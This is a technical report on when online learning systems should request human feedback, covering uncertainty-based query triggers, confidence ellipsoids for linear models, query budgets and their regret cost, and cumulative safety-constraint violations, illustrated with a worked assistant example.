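# When should a learning system ask? Uncertainty-triggered queries, soft safety constraints and the cost of a query budget

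## What is being asked, and what has to be counted

Many machine-learning systems keep learning while people use them. Such a system makes a long series of choices, and at some of them it can stop and request feedback from a person, who grades what it did, shows what they would have done instead, or warns that it crossed a limit. The feedback improves later choices but takes up the person's time. Requesting it at every step would save nobody any work, but a system that never requests it can repeat a mistake indefinitely because nothing in its own experience exposes the error. Theorists look for rules between these extremes and try to prove how many questions a rule will produce and, while the system learns, how much performance it gives up and how far it exceeds safety limits.

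The question first arose in classification. In selective sampling, an algorithm sees unlabelled items one at a time and decides for each whether to request the label. *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006), which cites forerunners from 1990 and 1997, makes this decision at random. If the current model gives an item the score p, the algorithm requests the label with probability b/(b + |p|), where b is a setting. With b = 1, it always requests the label of an item exactly on the boundary between the classes (p = 0), and it requests the label of an item with a score of 9 one time in ten. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) is stricter. Its learner may answer "I don't know" and then see an observation of the true value, but every prediction it does make must be accurate to within a fixed tolerance, and a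 single bad one fails the whole run. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, extended the question to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. Its agent sees the reward for an action only if it asks, and each request subtracts a fixed amount from its total reward.

### Rounds, situations and choices

Learning runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner receives a situation, picks an action and decides whether to query. A query is one request for feedback, and it counts even if the answer doesn't help. The oracle answers queries and can be a person, another model or an expert policy (a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation). *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses Zₜ = 1 if the learner queries in round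 t and Zₜ = 0 otherwise. The trigger is the rule that sets Zₜ.

Rounds without a query still count toward the learner's score, because otherwise it could improve that score by choosing not to query. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues count prediction mistakes even when the true label stays unknown, and *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) likewise counts rewards that the agent chose not to observe.

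As an example, suppose an assistant program answers T = 100,000 requests. For each request it chooses among several candidate replies, each described by d = 5 numerical features, such as its length or the number of facts it cites. A reply's reward is a weighted sum of the five features and lies between 0 and 1. The assistant must learn the weights. Sending any reply other than the best candidate loses at least 0.2 in reward. A reviewer can grade a reply, compare two replies, or say whether a reply crosses a safety limit.

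An assistant faces a bandit problem if each choice brings an immediate reward and has no effect on later requests. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, choices can affect later situations. An assistant that edits a folder of files over twenty steps works in an MDP, since a file it deletes at step 3 is missing at step 4. Learning in an MDP usually proceeds in episodes of a fixed number of steps, with a possible query at every step. The effect of choices on later situations also changes which questions are worth asking. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting board in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game whatever the player does. A reward attached to it cannot affect any decision, so a question about that reward is wasted.

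Their model also assumes that answers come without delay and concern only the action just taken. Both assumptions would be harder to satisfy with a real reviewer. As Krueger and colleagues point out, keeping a person on call is itself expensive. A count of queries leaves out that expense.

### What an answer can tell the learner

A reward value is the most direct answer. The reviewer grades a reply 0.7, perhaps with some error. Since all replies share the same five features, this grade also helps estimate the rewards of ungraded replies. It does not directly show whether a better reply was available.

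An expert's action, by contrast, identifies a good choice but doesn't show how much worse the others were. The expert may also be unsure. Sekhari and colleagues model the expert's answer as a random draw and define the expert's margin as the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the second most likely. When the margin is close to zero, even a perfect copy of the expert's model could not predict the next answer with confidence, and asking again mostly adds noise. A mentor is an oracle that answers by showing what it would do in the current situation. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky, so the mentor's answer is also the action taken.

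In a comparison, a reviewer picks the better of two replies. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, model the probability that the reviewer prefers the first reply as μ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and μ is a link function, an increasing function that converts the difference into a probability. Because this probability depends only on the difference, comparisons cannot show whether both replies are good or both are poor. A comparison can also be weak evidence of which reply is better. If μ is the logistic function, a common choice, and the rewards differ by 0.2, the reviewer picks the better reply only about 55% of the time.

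The last kind of answer is a safety label, which records whether an action or a whole trajectory breaks the limit. It does not measure how far a reply exceeds the limit or how useful the reply is, so an assistant that refused every request might be labelled safe every time. Much of the mathematics of safety limits assumes more detailed feedback. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026), for example, the learner sees a numerical cost for every constraint after every action, without having to ask. Guarantees from that setting do not automatically apply to a learner that gets only a yes or no, and only when it asks.

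### Regret and the number of questions

Regret, R, is the total reward lost compared with a stated reference policy:

R = Σₜ [ r(xₜ, a*ₜ) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the situation in round t, aₜ is the learner's action, a*ₜ is the reference policy's action, and the sum runs over all T rounds. The meaning of low regret depends on the reference policy. Ji and colleagues use a policy that takes the best action in every situation. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses the agent's best mentor, so low regret there means only that the agent did about as well as that mentor, who may not be very good. When a query asks the user to compare two replies, regret can be counted for one reply or both. Ji and colleagues count only the first, reasoning that the user picks the better reply and the other does no harm.

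The gap, Δ, is the smallest difference in reward between the best action and any worse one, over all situations. In the example, Δ = 0.2. Each wrong choice adds at least Δ to the regret R, so there can be at most R/Δ wrong choices. A regret of 1,000 therefore means that at most 5,000 of the 100,000 replies were not the best available. A large gap also makes the best reply easier to recognise. But assuming a positive gap is optimistic over 100,000 varied requests, because a single request with two nearly equal replies can bring Δ close to zero.

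Query complexity, Q, is simply the number of queries over the T rounds:

Q = Σₜ Zₜ

Krueger and colleagues combine this count with regret. They give each observation a weight c and minimize the expected value of R + cQ. If c = 0.5, then 2,000 questions count as much as 1,000 units of lost reward. The single figure is convenient when somebody can say how much reply quality a minute of a reviewer's time is worth, but that is seldom easy. Ji and colleagues report R and Q separately and let whoever pays the reviewer decide how to weigh them.

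A fixed cost c per observation raises the growth of worst-case regret from T^(1/2), the rate in an ordinary bandit, to T^(2/3), according to Krueger and colleagues. For T = 100,000, ignoring constants, that is roughly 316 against 2,150. The difference comes from pairs of actions that are almost equally good. An ordinary bandit learner loses little by trying both for a long time. A learner that incurs c for each observation needs just as many observations, and c does not shrink as the actions get closer in value.

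### Adding up broken limits

A safety limit assigns every action a cost and sets a ceiling, α, on it. Write gₜ for the expected cost of what the learner does in round t. The violation, V, adds up the excess over the ceiling and counts every round below the ceiling as zero:

V = Σₜ max(0, gₜ − α)

With several limits, the usual practice is to compute this sum for each and report the largest. Three rounds with α = 0.10 show what the max is for:

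| Round | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Added to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.20 |

The plain sum is zero, which hides the violations. Over a long run, the gap between the plain sum and V grows large. If an assistant's expected cost alternates between 0.20 and 0.00 for 100,000 rounds, the plain sum is zero and V is 5,000.

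*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) drew attention to these "error cancellations", and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, showed that they occur in practice. A popular family of algorithms raises a penalty after a breach and lowers it after a safe episode. The resulting policies swing back and forth around the solution, and averaging hides the swings, so a learner can be unsafe in every second episode and still score zero on the cancelling measure. Müller and colleagues remark that driving with excessive care in the next episode does not make up for having crashed the vehicle into a wall. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (constrained MDPs), add the examples of automated anaesthesia and of power grids, where breaches build up mechanical or thermal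 stress. Cancellation is appropriate where the limit applies to a total, such as a monthly spending cap. For harm to people or equipment, the positive sum is the better measure, though it gives the same V for a thousand breaches of 0.001 as for one breach of 1.

When there are limits, regret is measured against the best policy that respects them. A learner that breaks the limits can earn more than that policy, which makes its regret for that round negative. A low R therefore means little unless V is also known.

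A soft constraint is a limit that the learner may exceed during learning, provided that V stays small. Formally, V must grow more slowly than T, so that the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. Bollini and colleagues obtain growth of about √T for both R and V. A strict constraint must hold in every round with high probability, which is possible only if the learner starts with a policy it can rely on to be safe. Even then, an individual reply can turn out badly, because a constraint counts as satisfied when the expected cost is below the ceiling, as Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) state in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (multi-armed bandits).

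The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Most authors say "hard" where this report uses "strict". But *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard constraint violation" for V, the sum without cancellation, which can be well above zero. Zuo and colleagues call that sum "strong violation", and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) calls it "positive cumulative violation".

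### Doubt, and a limit on questions

Li and colleagues use a small navigation problem to show why a learner needs a measure of its own uncertainty. Three paths lead to a goal, and the cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. An agent that takes the middle path observes a total cost of 13, fits a plausible set of weights, and predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so it keeps taking the middle path forever. The top path actually costs 12, but the agent never observes anything that contradicts its estimate.

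The remedy is to keep every set of weights that fits the observations. All of them agree on the middle path but disagree about two stretches of the top path, so the agent should ask about those stretches. The confidence set is the collection of models consistent with the answers so far, built to contain the true model with high probability. Its confidence width for a prediction is how much the models in the set disagree about it. A width-based trigger queries when the width exceeds a threshold, Γ. In the algorithm of Ji and colleagues, the agent queries in every round when Γ = 0, and a higher Γ leads to fewer queries at the risk of acting on a wrong estimate.

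Asking only where the surviving models disagree can keep Q far below T. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar has n regular patrons. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict which groups will fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. Each question on which the remaining assignments disagree eliminates at least one of them, so 89 questions are enough for any number of evenings. If the model is a weighted sum of d features and the answers contain no errors, d questions are enough, which means five for the assistant.

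The bound is much larger when answers can contain errors. Li and colleagues quote one on the order of d³/ε⁴ for this case, where ε is the tolerance. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, half the gap, the bound is 1.25 million before constants. That is more than twelve times the number of requests the assistant will ever see, so the guarantee doesn't help a reviewer with limited hours.

The query budget, B, accounts for the reviewer's hours. B is the maximum number of questions a method may ask, set in advance, while Q is the number it actually asks. With B = 500, the reviewer sees at most one request in 200. Once the assistant has asked 500 questions, it has to act on its current estimate, however wide the confidence set still is.

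## Turning a confidence set into a rule for asking

A learner must be able to measure the disagreement among the surviving models if it is to ask only where they disagree. In the bar example, it can check all 90 models one by one. The assistant needs a formula because its five weights can take infinitely many values. Such a formula exists for linear models, such as the assistant's weighted sum.

### Building the set

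Most work on linear models follows the construction by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011). Write φ for the features of a reply and θ* for the true weights, so that the expected reward is φᵀθ*. The learner has received grades yᵢ for replies with features φᵢ. It starts by finding the estimate θ̂, the weights θ that minimize

[ sum over queried rounds of (yᵢ − φᵢᵀθ)² ] + λ‖θ‖²

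The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which pulls the estimate towards zero and gives a unique solution even when the learner has seen fewer than five different replies. With λ = 1, a single grade of 0.7 for a reply that has only the first feature, at value 1, gives that feature an estimated weight of 0.35. After 24 such grades, the estimate is 0.672.

Next the learner records which directions in feature space its queries have covered:

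Σ = λI + [ sum over queried rounds of φᵢφᵢᵀ ]

Here I is the identity matrix, so before any queries Σ has λ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The single query above raises the first diagonal entry from 1 to 2 and leaves the others at 1.

The confidence set contains every θ that lies within a radius β of the estimate, with distance measured through Σ:

√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ β

This set is an ellipsoid, short in directions that many queries have covered and long in the others. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that it contains the true weights in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

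β = σ √( 2 ln( √(det Σ / det λI) / δ ) ) + S√λ

The constant σ bounds the noise in the grades, S bounds the length of θ*, and det Σ, the determinant of Σ, grows with every query. The first term allows for noise and the second for the pull towards zero.

Finally, the learner computes the width for a particular reply, meaning the largest difference between the estimate's prediction and that of any other model in the set:

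width(φ) = β √( φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ )

The two most extreme models in the set differ by twice this amount. With β = 1, every reply of length 1 starts with a width of 1. After the single query on the first feature, the width is 0.71 for a reply with only that feature, 0.91 for a reply with 0.6 of the first feature and 0.8 of the second, and still 1 for a reply with only the second.

### Why skipped rounds stay out

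Only queried rounds enter Σ. Suppose the assistant handled 1,000 requests of one kind without asking about any of them. If it added them all to Σ, the width for that kind of request would fall from 1 to about 0.03, although the assistant had learned nothing about the reward. It would then not ask about later requests of that kind, simply because they were familiar.

Leaving those rounds out does not harm the statistics. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), by the same three authors, analyzes a case with a single feature, which equals 1 in the rounds the learner uses and 0 in those it skips. The paper's bound on the accumulated noise depends on the number of rounds used, while a standard alternative also depends on the number of rounds elapsed. For 24 answers spread over 100,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05 and noise between −1 and 1, the paper's bound is about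 16 and the alternative is about 27. An assistant that goes 50,000 requests without a query can therefore keep its confidence set unchanged.

The proof requires the learner to decide whether to use a round before it sees that round's noise, though the decision may depend on all earlier answers. A learner that discarded surprisingly low grades as probable mistakes would break this condition, and its confidence widths would no longer be valid.

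### Three triggers

The simplest rule is to ask when the width for the chosen reply exceeds the threshold Γ. Zhang, He and colleagues designed this test to select data in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023). Their learner sees every reward but learns only from those where the width is large. Ji and colleagues adapted the test to decide when to query.

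The learner combines this test with an optimistic choice of action, sending the reply with the highest sum of estimate and width. As long as the true weights lie in the confidence set, that sum is at least the reward of the best reply, so the reply sent falls short of the best by at most twice its own width. If the gap is 0.2 and the reply sent has a width below 0.1, it must be the best one, and skipping the query loses no reward. But the designer has to know the gap Δ to set Γ. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB, an older algorithm that sorts rounds into levels with thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, achieves regret of the same order without knowing Δ.

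A second rule is to query whenever the models in the confidence set do not all choose the same action. Sekhari and colleagues use this rule when the expert says only whether the learner's action was right. The rule needs no threshold, and the learner does not query about uncertainty that could not change its decision.

For full expert answers, Sekhari and colleagues use a third trigger. Their algorithm, SAGE, queries when the predicted margin, the lead of the top action over the runner-up, is at most 2γ times the width. Here the width covers the scores of all actions together. The constant γ depends on the link function and equals 1 when the scores are themselves probabilities.

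The table applies the triggers to three requests, with Γ = 0.2 and γ = 1. Each range covers the scores predicted by the models in the confidence set, and the scores vary independently within their ranges. For the margin trigger, the table simplifies the width to the largest error in any single score.

| Request | Predicted scores | Width trigger | Disagreement trigger | Margin trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
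| 1 | A: 0.75 ± 0.22; B: 0.25 ± 0.22 | Ask | Skip | Skip |
| 2 | A: 0.52 ± 0.05; B: 0.48 ± 0.05 | Skip | Ask | Ask |
| 3 | A: 0.80 ± 0.02; B: 0.50 ± 0.02; C: 0.30 ± 0.25 | Skip | Skip | Ask |

In request 1, the learner is unsure of both scores, but A's lowest value, 0.53, is above B's highest, 0.47, so a grade would improve the model without changing the reply. Request 2 is a near tie between two well-understood replies. The width trigger skips it because sending A can lose at most 0.06. Assuming a gap of 0.2 rules out such requests, but without that assumption the loss can recur in every similar round. The other two triggers give different results on request 3, because reply C is poorly understood, which makes the overall width large, yet no model in the set ranks it first.

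The better rule depends on the purpose. Asking about request 1 now helps a learner that will see the same features again in choices where the actions are closer in value. If the reviewer's time is the main concern, the disagreement trigger wastes less of it on settled choices, but the learner must search the confidence set for any model that prefers a different action.

### Why the questions stop

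Suppose λ = 1 and β = 1, and the assistant keeps receiving replies whose only nonzero feature is the same each time and has value 1. After n queries, the entry of Σ for that feature is 1 + n and the width is 1/√(1 + n). With Γ = 0.2, the trigger fires until 1 + n reaches 25, which takes 24 queries. Five such directions, at right angles to one another, take 120 queries. Halving Γ to 0.1 roughly quadruples the number of queries, to 99 for each direction and 495 for all five.

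Real replies mix their features, so a general proof needs another way to count. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that each query multiplies det Σ by 1 + w², where w = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) is the width without β. If every query has w above Γ, then Q queries multiply the determinant by more than (1 + Γ²)^Q. But features of limited length can raise it only so far. With λ = 1 and features of length at most 1, the two facts together give

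(1 + Γ²)^Q ≤ (1 + Q/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially in Q, while the right side grows only as a power of Q, so the inequality fails beyond some Q and no further queries can occur.

Ji and colleagues, adapting a lemma from Zhang and colleagues, put this argument into closed form:

Q ≤ 16 d Γ⁻² ln(3LS/Γ)

Here L bounds the length of the feature vector that enters Σ. For a comparison, that vector is the difference between the features of the two replies. The lemma sets λ = 1/S² and applies for Γ up to 1. With d = 5 and L = S = 1, the possible counts are:

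| Way of counting | Γ = 0.2 | Γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate unit directions | 120 | 495 |
| Determinant inequality, solved numerically | 614 | 3,256 |
| Intermediate inequality in the proof of Ji and colleagues | 1,411 | 7,284 |
| Closed-form bound | 5,416 | 27,210 |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from simplifications in the proof. Some of it is real, because certain sequences of requests can keep the width high for longer. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) constructs such a sequence in one dimension, making each input just enough longer than the last to offset what the learner has gained from earlier answers. For Γ = 0.2, the first input would have length 0.2 and each later one would be about 2% longer. The width would stay at the threshold for about 82 queries, compared with 24 for inputs of length 1. Five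 directions would allow about 410 queries, so the true worst case lies between roughly 410 and 614.

The bound is therefore useful for showing how it scales, and a designer should not read 5,416 as a forecast of the reviewer's workload. The bound grows with the number of features and with 1/Γ², but it does not contain T, so it would be the same for ten million requests as for 100,000.

The count of 120 is also optimistic because it sets β = 1. Since grades lie between 0 and 1, we can take σ = 0.5. With S = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives β ≈ 3.35 after 24 queries in each direction, so the width is 0.67 instead of 0.2. Reducing the full width to 0.2 takes 399 queries per direction, or about 2,000 in all. Ji and colleagues compare Γ with w alone, so their count does not include β. The accuracy of a prediction made without a query still depends on β, so they choose Γ small enough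 that 2βΓ < Δ.

### Models that are not linear

Sekhari and colleagues prove a guarantee for an arbitrary class of models F, provided that the expert's answers follow one fixed model in the class. Their learner uses online regression, which predicts each answer and updates after seeing it. Here it sees answers, and so updates, only in rounds with a query. Let ρ be the regression's excess prediction loss compared with the best model in F. This is on the order of the logarithm of the number of models for a finite class, and d ln T for a linear class.

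Suppose there are two actions, and a positive score favours the first while a negative score favours the second. With high probability, the true score differs from the estimate by at most the confidence width. If the estimate is farther from zero than this width, both scores have the same sign, so the learner already picks the action the expert is more likely to choose and loses nothing by skipping the query. The learner queries only when the estimate is no farther than this from zero, so the true score is then at most twice the width from zero. Once the width falls below ε/3, only requests on which the expert's margin is below ε can trigger a query.

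Write T_ε for the number of rounds in which the expert's margin is at most ε, and E for the eluder dimension, a measure of the model class. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, SAGE guarantees

regret ≤ ε T_ε + ρ/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + ρE/ε²

Regret is the expected number of extra disagreements with the expert's answers, compared with a learner that knows the expert's model. Each bound holds for every ε, so the tightest one applies, and the algorithm does not need to know which ε gives it. Suppose the reviewer names the preferred reply and always has a margin above 0.2. For the assistant, ρ is then about 58 and E about 5, which gives bounds of about 290 on regret and 7,200 on queries. If 3,000 of the requests had smaller margins, the bounds at ε = 0.2 would rise by 600 for regret and 3,000 for queries, because each near tie adds only 0.2 to the regret bound but a full query to the query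 bound.

The eluder dimension, E, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at every step, some model nearly matches the truth on all earlier inputs but differs noticeably on the next one. In a linear class, answers in d independent directions largely determine the rest, so E is on the order of d. According to *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022), a count similar to the one above, of large widths in linear models, already appears in the 2013 paper by Russo and Van Roy from which Sekhari and colleagues take the eluder dimension.

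For a finite class, E is at most the number of models minus one. For the bar with ten patrons, this maximum is 89, which is also the number of questions that suffice. A class can reach the maximum when its models differ only in isolated exceptions. For example, a class for 1,000 kinds of request could have one model in which the reviewer accepts every kind and 1,000 models in which the reviewer rejects exactly one, a different kind in each. Even after the reviewer accepts 999 kinds, the answer for the last is still uncertain, so E is 1,000. The regret bound stays small because the logarithm of the number of models is only about 7, but the query bound becomes large.

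No algorithm can avoid this limitation in general. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T on some problem. For T = 100,000, √T is about 316. Their upper bound holds even when an adversary chooses the requests. When requests are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the bound for a modified algorithm replaces E with a quantity that is never larger.

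The query bound also depends on the form of the expert's answer. If the expert says only whether the chosen action was right, the learner has to try candidate actions, and the bound contains ρ³ and E². With the assistant's numbers, the bound is far above 100,000, so the only guarantee left is at most one query per request.

Sekhari and colleagues extend the margin trigger to imitation learning, where the learner's actions determine which situations it meets next and the expert says what to do in them. They show that when the expert's answers are noisy, the number of examples needed to learn from recorded demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Asking during the task avoids this growth. Their bounds count near ties only at steps that the expert's best policy would reach, so confusing situations that the learner reaches by straying from that policy do not increase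 the bounds. On Cartpole, a standard test in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, their method matched learners that query at every step while asking substantially fewer questions. That experiment used neural networks, for which the exact width is impractical to compute, so designers need substitutes.

### What breaks the rule

In a linear model, the width without β depends only on the features of the queried replies, not on their grades. A width trigger can therefore stop triggering queries on schedule even if the answers contradict the model, and the query count alone would look normal. To make such a fault detectable, the query log has to record the prediction, the width and the answer for each question.

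The model class may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues show that if the reward differs from the best weighted sum by up to ζ, the radius β must grow by ζ√Q. With ζ = 0.05 and 2,000 queries, β grows by 2.2. It would have to grow by 15.8 if the learner used all 100,000 rounds in its regression, so selecting data limits the increase. Zhang and colleagues also find that, up to logarithmic factors, efficient learning is possible when ζ is below Δ/√d and impossible above it. For the assistant, that limit is about 0.09.

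If the model class is wrong, the log will show errors that follow a pattern and do not shrink with more answers. For example, if reviewers like medium-length replies, a model with a single weight for length will overrate very short and very long replies and underrate those in between. Zhang and colleagues cite Ghosh and colleagues (2017), whose method first tests for linearity and, if the test fails, switches to an algorithm that treats every action separately.

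A width can also be too small when the model class is correct. The designer may have underestimated the noise, or used a formula for independent data even though the learner's earlier answers influence which replies it sends next. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier papers that contain the second mistake. A learner whose widths are too small makes few queries, stops asking early, and receives average grades outside the predicted range. Averages are the better check because a single noisy grade may fall outside a valid range. With δ = 0.05, the true mean should stay inside every range for the whole run in at least 95 runs out of 100, so even one clear and repeated miss is a warning. Widths that are too large lead to a long series of questions whose answers only confirm the predictions.

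If users start sending new kinds of requests, the replies have features in directions that Σ has hardly covered. The widths are then large, so the learner sends a burst of queries, which dies down as it learns about the new requests. The guarantees still hold, because they allow the requests to change arbitrarily.

The confidence set is valid only if the true weights stay fixed. If the reviewers adopt a new policy on citations, Σ still includes all the answers given under the old one. The widths stay small, so the assistant keeps sending replies that the reviewers would now reject, and its log contains no new queries. The change can appear in the log only if some queries are sent regardless of width. The randomized rule of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues meets this condition because its probability of asking never reaches zero. A designer can get the same protection by sending a random one in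 500 requests to the reviewer. This adds about 200 queries over the run, and after a policy change the first affected answer arrives after about 500 requests on average.

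## Setting a query budget and working out what it costs in reward

A trigger selects which requests go to the reviewer, but the total number of questions worth asking depends on what the reviewer's time costs and how much reward another answer would save.

### Budget, price or separate count

A designer can account for questions by setting a hard budget B, by adding a penalty c per question and minimizing R + cQ, or by choosing a threshold Γ and reporting Q alongside R. None of these methods accounts for violations, V, which need a separate limit.

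A hard budget suits a designer whose reviewers have a fixed number of hours, or one who cannot say how much reward to give up to avoid a question. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, give the example of a recommendation system that annoys its users by requesting ratings too often. Nobody has a clear way to weigh that annoyance against recommendation quality. However, a budget does not show whether the last question was worth asking.

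Setting a price c per question makes sense when reward and reviewing time can be measured in the same unit, usually money. The learner can then keep asking until another answer would cost more than it saves. But nothing caps the number of questions in a given week, and if c is wrong, the learner will ask too many or too few.

Reporting the query count separately is useful for comparing methods, or when B or c has not yet been agreed. Designers can run the learner with several thresholds and plot R against Q. However, reviewers cannot know their workload before the run.

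### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose for the moment that the assistant ignores the five features and simply picks one of K = 5 fixed reply styles. It has B = 1,000 questions and divides them equally, so each style gets 200 grades. The average of n grades is off by roughly 1/√n, which is about 0.07 here. The assistant may therefore settle on a style that is worse than the best one by about 0.07, and over 100,000 requests that adds up to a regret of about 7,070. In general the figure is

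T·√(K/B)

With B = 4,000 it falls to about 3,540. Halving the regret takes four times as many questions.

*Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (Cheng, Zhou and Ji, 2023) proves that this rate is the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, meaning the best guarantee that any algorithm can give against the hardest problem. In the paper's model, an adversary fixes in advance a loss between 0 and 1 for every action in every round. The learner makes B observations in total, each of which reveals the loss of one action in one round, and its regret is measured against the best single action for the whole run. The rate is the same whether the learner observes only the losses of actions it takes or also those of some actions it does not take.

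That changes if the learner loses one unit of reward each time it switches to a different action. In the hardest problems that Cheng and colleagues construct, a learner that gets feedback only on its own actions gains useful information only when it switches. Once B reaches about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is 3,684 for the five styles, a larger budget no longer reduces its regret, which also stays at about 3,684. If the reviewer could also grade replies that the assistant did not send, 10,000 questions would reduce the regret to about 2,240.

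All these figures ignore constant factors, which are large. Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for rewards that follow fixed distributions, but it is multiplied by 1/140. For B = 1,000, it rules out only a guarantee of regret below about 50. The rate is therefore good for comparing two budgets but poor for predicting the regret under either. It applies to graded replies; comparisons have a separate lower bound on the number of queries.

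### Matching the width to the budget

The simplest way to spend a budget is to ask whenever a question is available. Efroni and colleagues study a greedy learner that does this and, once the questions run out, picks at random among the policies it used while asking. They show that its regret has the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the requests come independently from one fixed distribution and the budget arrives on a schedule that doesn't depend on the requests.

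The greedy rule fails when the budget and the requests are related. For example, reviewers might work only in the morning, when most requests concern billing, while technical requests arrive at night. A greedy assistant then uses every question on billing and never learns anything about technical requests. Efroni and colleagues prove this with an example that has two kinds of situation and two actions. The budget grows by one question in about half the rounds, always rounds with the first kind of situation. The greedy learner's regret over T rounds is at least T/4. Over 100,000 rounds, that is at least 25,000, even though the learner has about 50,000 questions to ask.

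Their alternative, confidence-budget matching, holds questions back. Each round has four steps:

1. An optimistic algorithm chooses the action, as it would if feedback were free.
2. The learner looks up B(t), the number of questions granted up to round t. This includes the questions it has already asked.
3. It computes the confidence width for the chosen action, here the full distance between the upper and lower bounds on its reward.
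4. It asks if the width is at least α/√B(t). Otherwise it acts without asking.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the setting α is √K for K separate actions and d for a linear model. With K actions, the width after n answers is about 1/√n, so the learner asks about an action only if it has asked about that action fewer than B(t)/K times. With 1,000 questions and five styles, each style can use up to 200. In the billing example, the assistant would stop asking about billing once the width was small enough, leaving the unused questions for the night.

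By the same reasoning, the learner cannot exceed its query budget B. Every query needs a width above √(K/B), so the widths of Q queries add up to at least Q√(K/B). But widths shrink as answers come in, so the widths of Q queries spread over K actions can add up to only about √(KQ). Q can therefore be at most about B, and Efroni and colleagues choose the constants so that the limit is exactly B.

Their regret bounds below omit logarithmic factors. For the MDP, T is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps in each episode, N is the number of states, and L is the number of state-action-step combinations with nonzero reward.

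| Setting | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| K separate actions | √(KT) + √K · Σₜ 1/√B(t) |
| Linear model with d features | d · ( √T + Σₜ 1/√B(t) ) |
| MDP | √(NKH³T) + H³N²K + Σₜ [ H√(L/B(t)) + NKH²/B(t) ] |

The first bound is on expected regret, and the other two hold with high probability. For the assistant with all five features and 1,000 questions from the start, the linear bound is about 17,400. This is larger than the figure for five fixed styles, but it holds for any number of candidate replies, even when an adversary chooses the requests.

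Under the MDP bound, a budget that grows by one question per episode keeps regret at the same order as grading every step. An assistant that edits a folder over twenty steps could request one grade per episode instead of twenty. If few steps carry reward, it could ask even less often, but the designer must know an upper limit on L to set the threshold.

In all three settings, an adversary may choose the budget, even in response to what the learner has done. It may also choose the requests in the linear model and the starting state of each episode in the MDP. The rewards, however, must follow a fixed distribution for a given situation and action, and in the linear model a weighted sum must describe their average. The budget may never shrink, so an unused question stays available. This assumption would fail if the questions went to reviewers whose free hours expire at the end of the week.

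The bounds also depend on when questions become available. If 1,000 questions arrive steadily, one per hundred requests, the budget-dependent term for five styles is about 14,100, twice what it is when all 1,000 are available at the start. If they all become available in the last 1,000 rounds, the regret grows in proportion to T, because the learner has had no answers to learn from until then.

### Putting a price on each question

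With a price, the number of questions becomes something to calculate. Suppose the learner asks in the first n rounds and never again. The questions cost cn. After n answers it loses about 1/√n per round, which comes to about T/√n over the whole run. The total is

cn + T/√n

The derivative with respect to n is c − T/(2n^(3/2)), and it is zero at n = (T/2c)^(2/3). Putting this back into the total gives about 1.89·c^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For T = 100,000:

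| Price c | Best n | Cost of questions | Lost reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,154 | 1,077 | 2,154 | 3,232 |
| 1 | 1,357 | 1,357 | 2,714 | 4,072 |
| 10 | 292 | 2,924 | 5,848 | 8,772 |

At the best n, the lost reward is always twice the cost of the questions. Raising the cost per question, c, tenfold reduces the best n by a factor of 4.6 and raises the total of lost reward and question cost by a factor of 2.2. The total changes little near its minimum. At c = 1, asking twice as many questions as the best n raises the total by 14%, and asking half as many raises it by 11%, so a rough estimate of c is good enough.

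The same formula gives the penalty per question at which a given budget would be the best choice. For B = 500, that penalty is about 4.5 units of reward. A reply is worth at most 1, so a designer who chose this budget freely would be willing to give up more than four perfect replies to avoid one question. B = 500 is therefore probably too small, unless the reviewers have no more hours.

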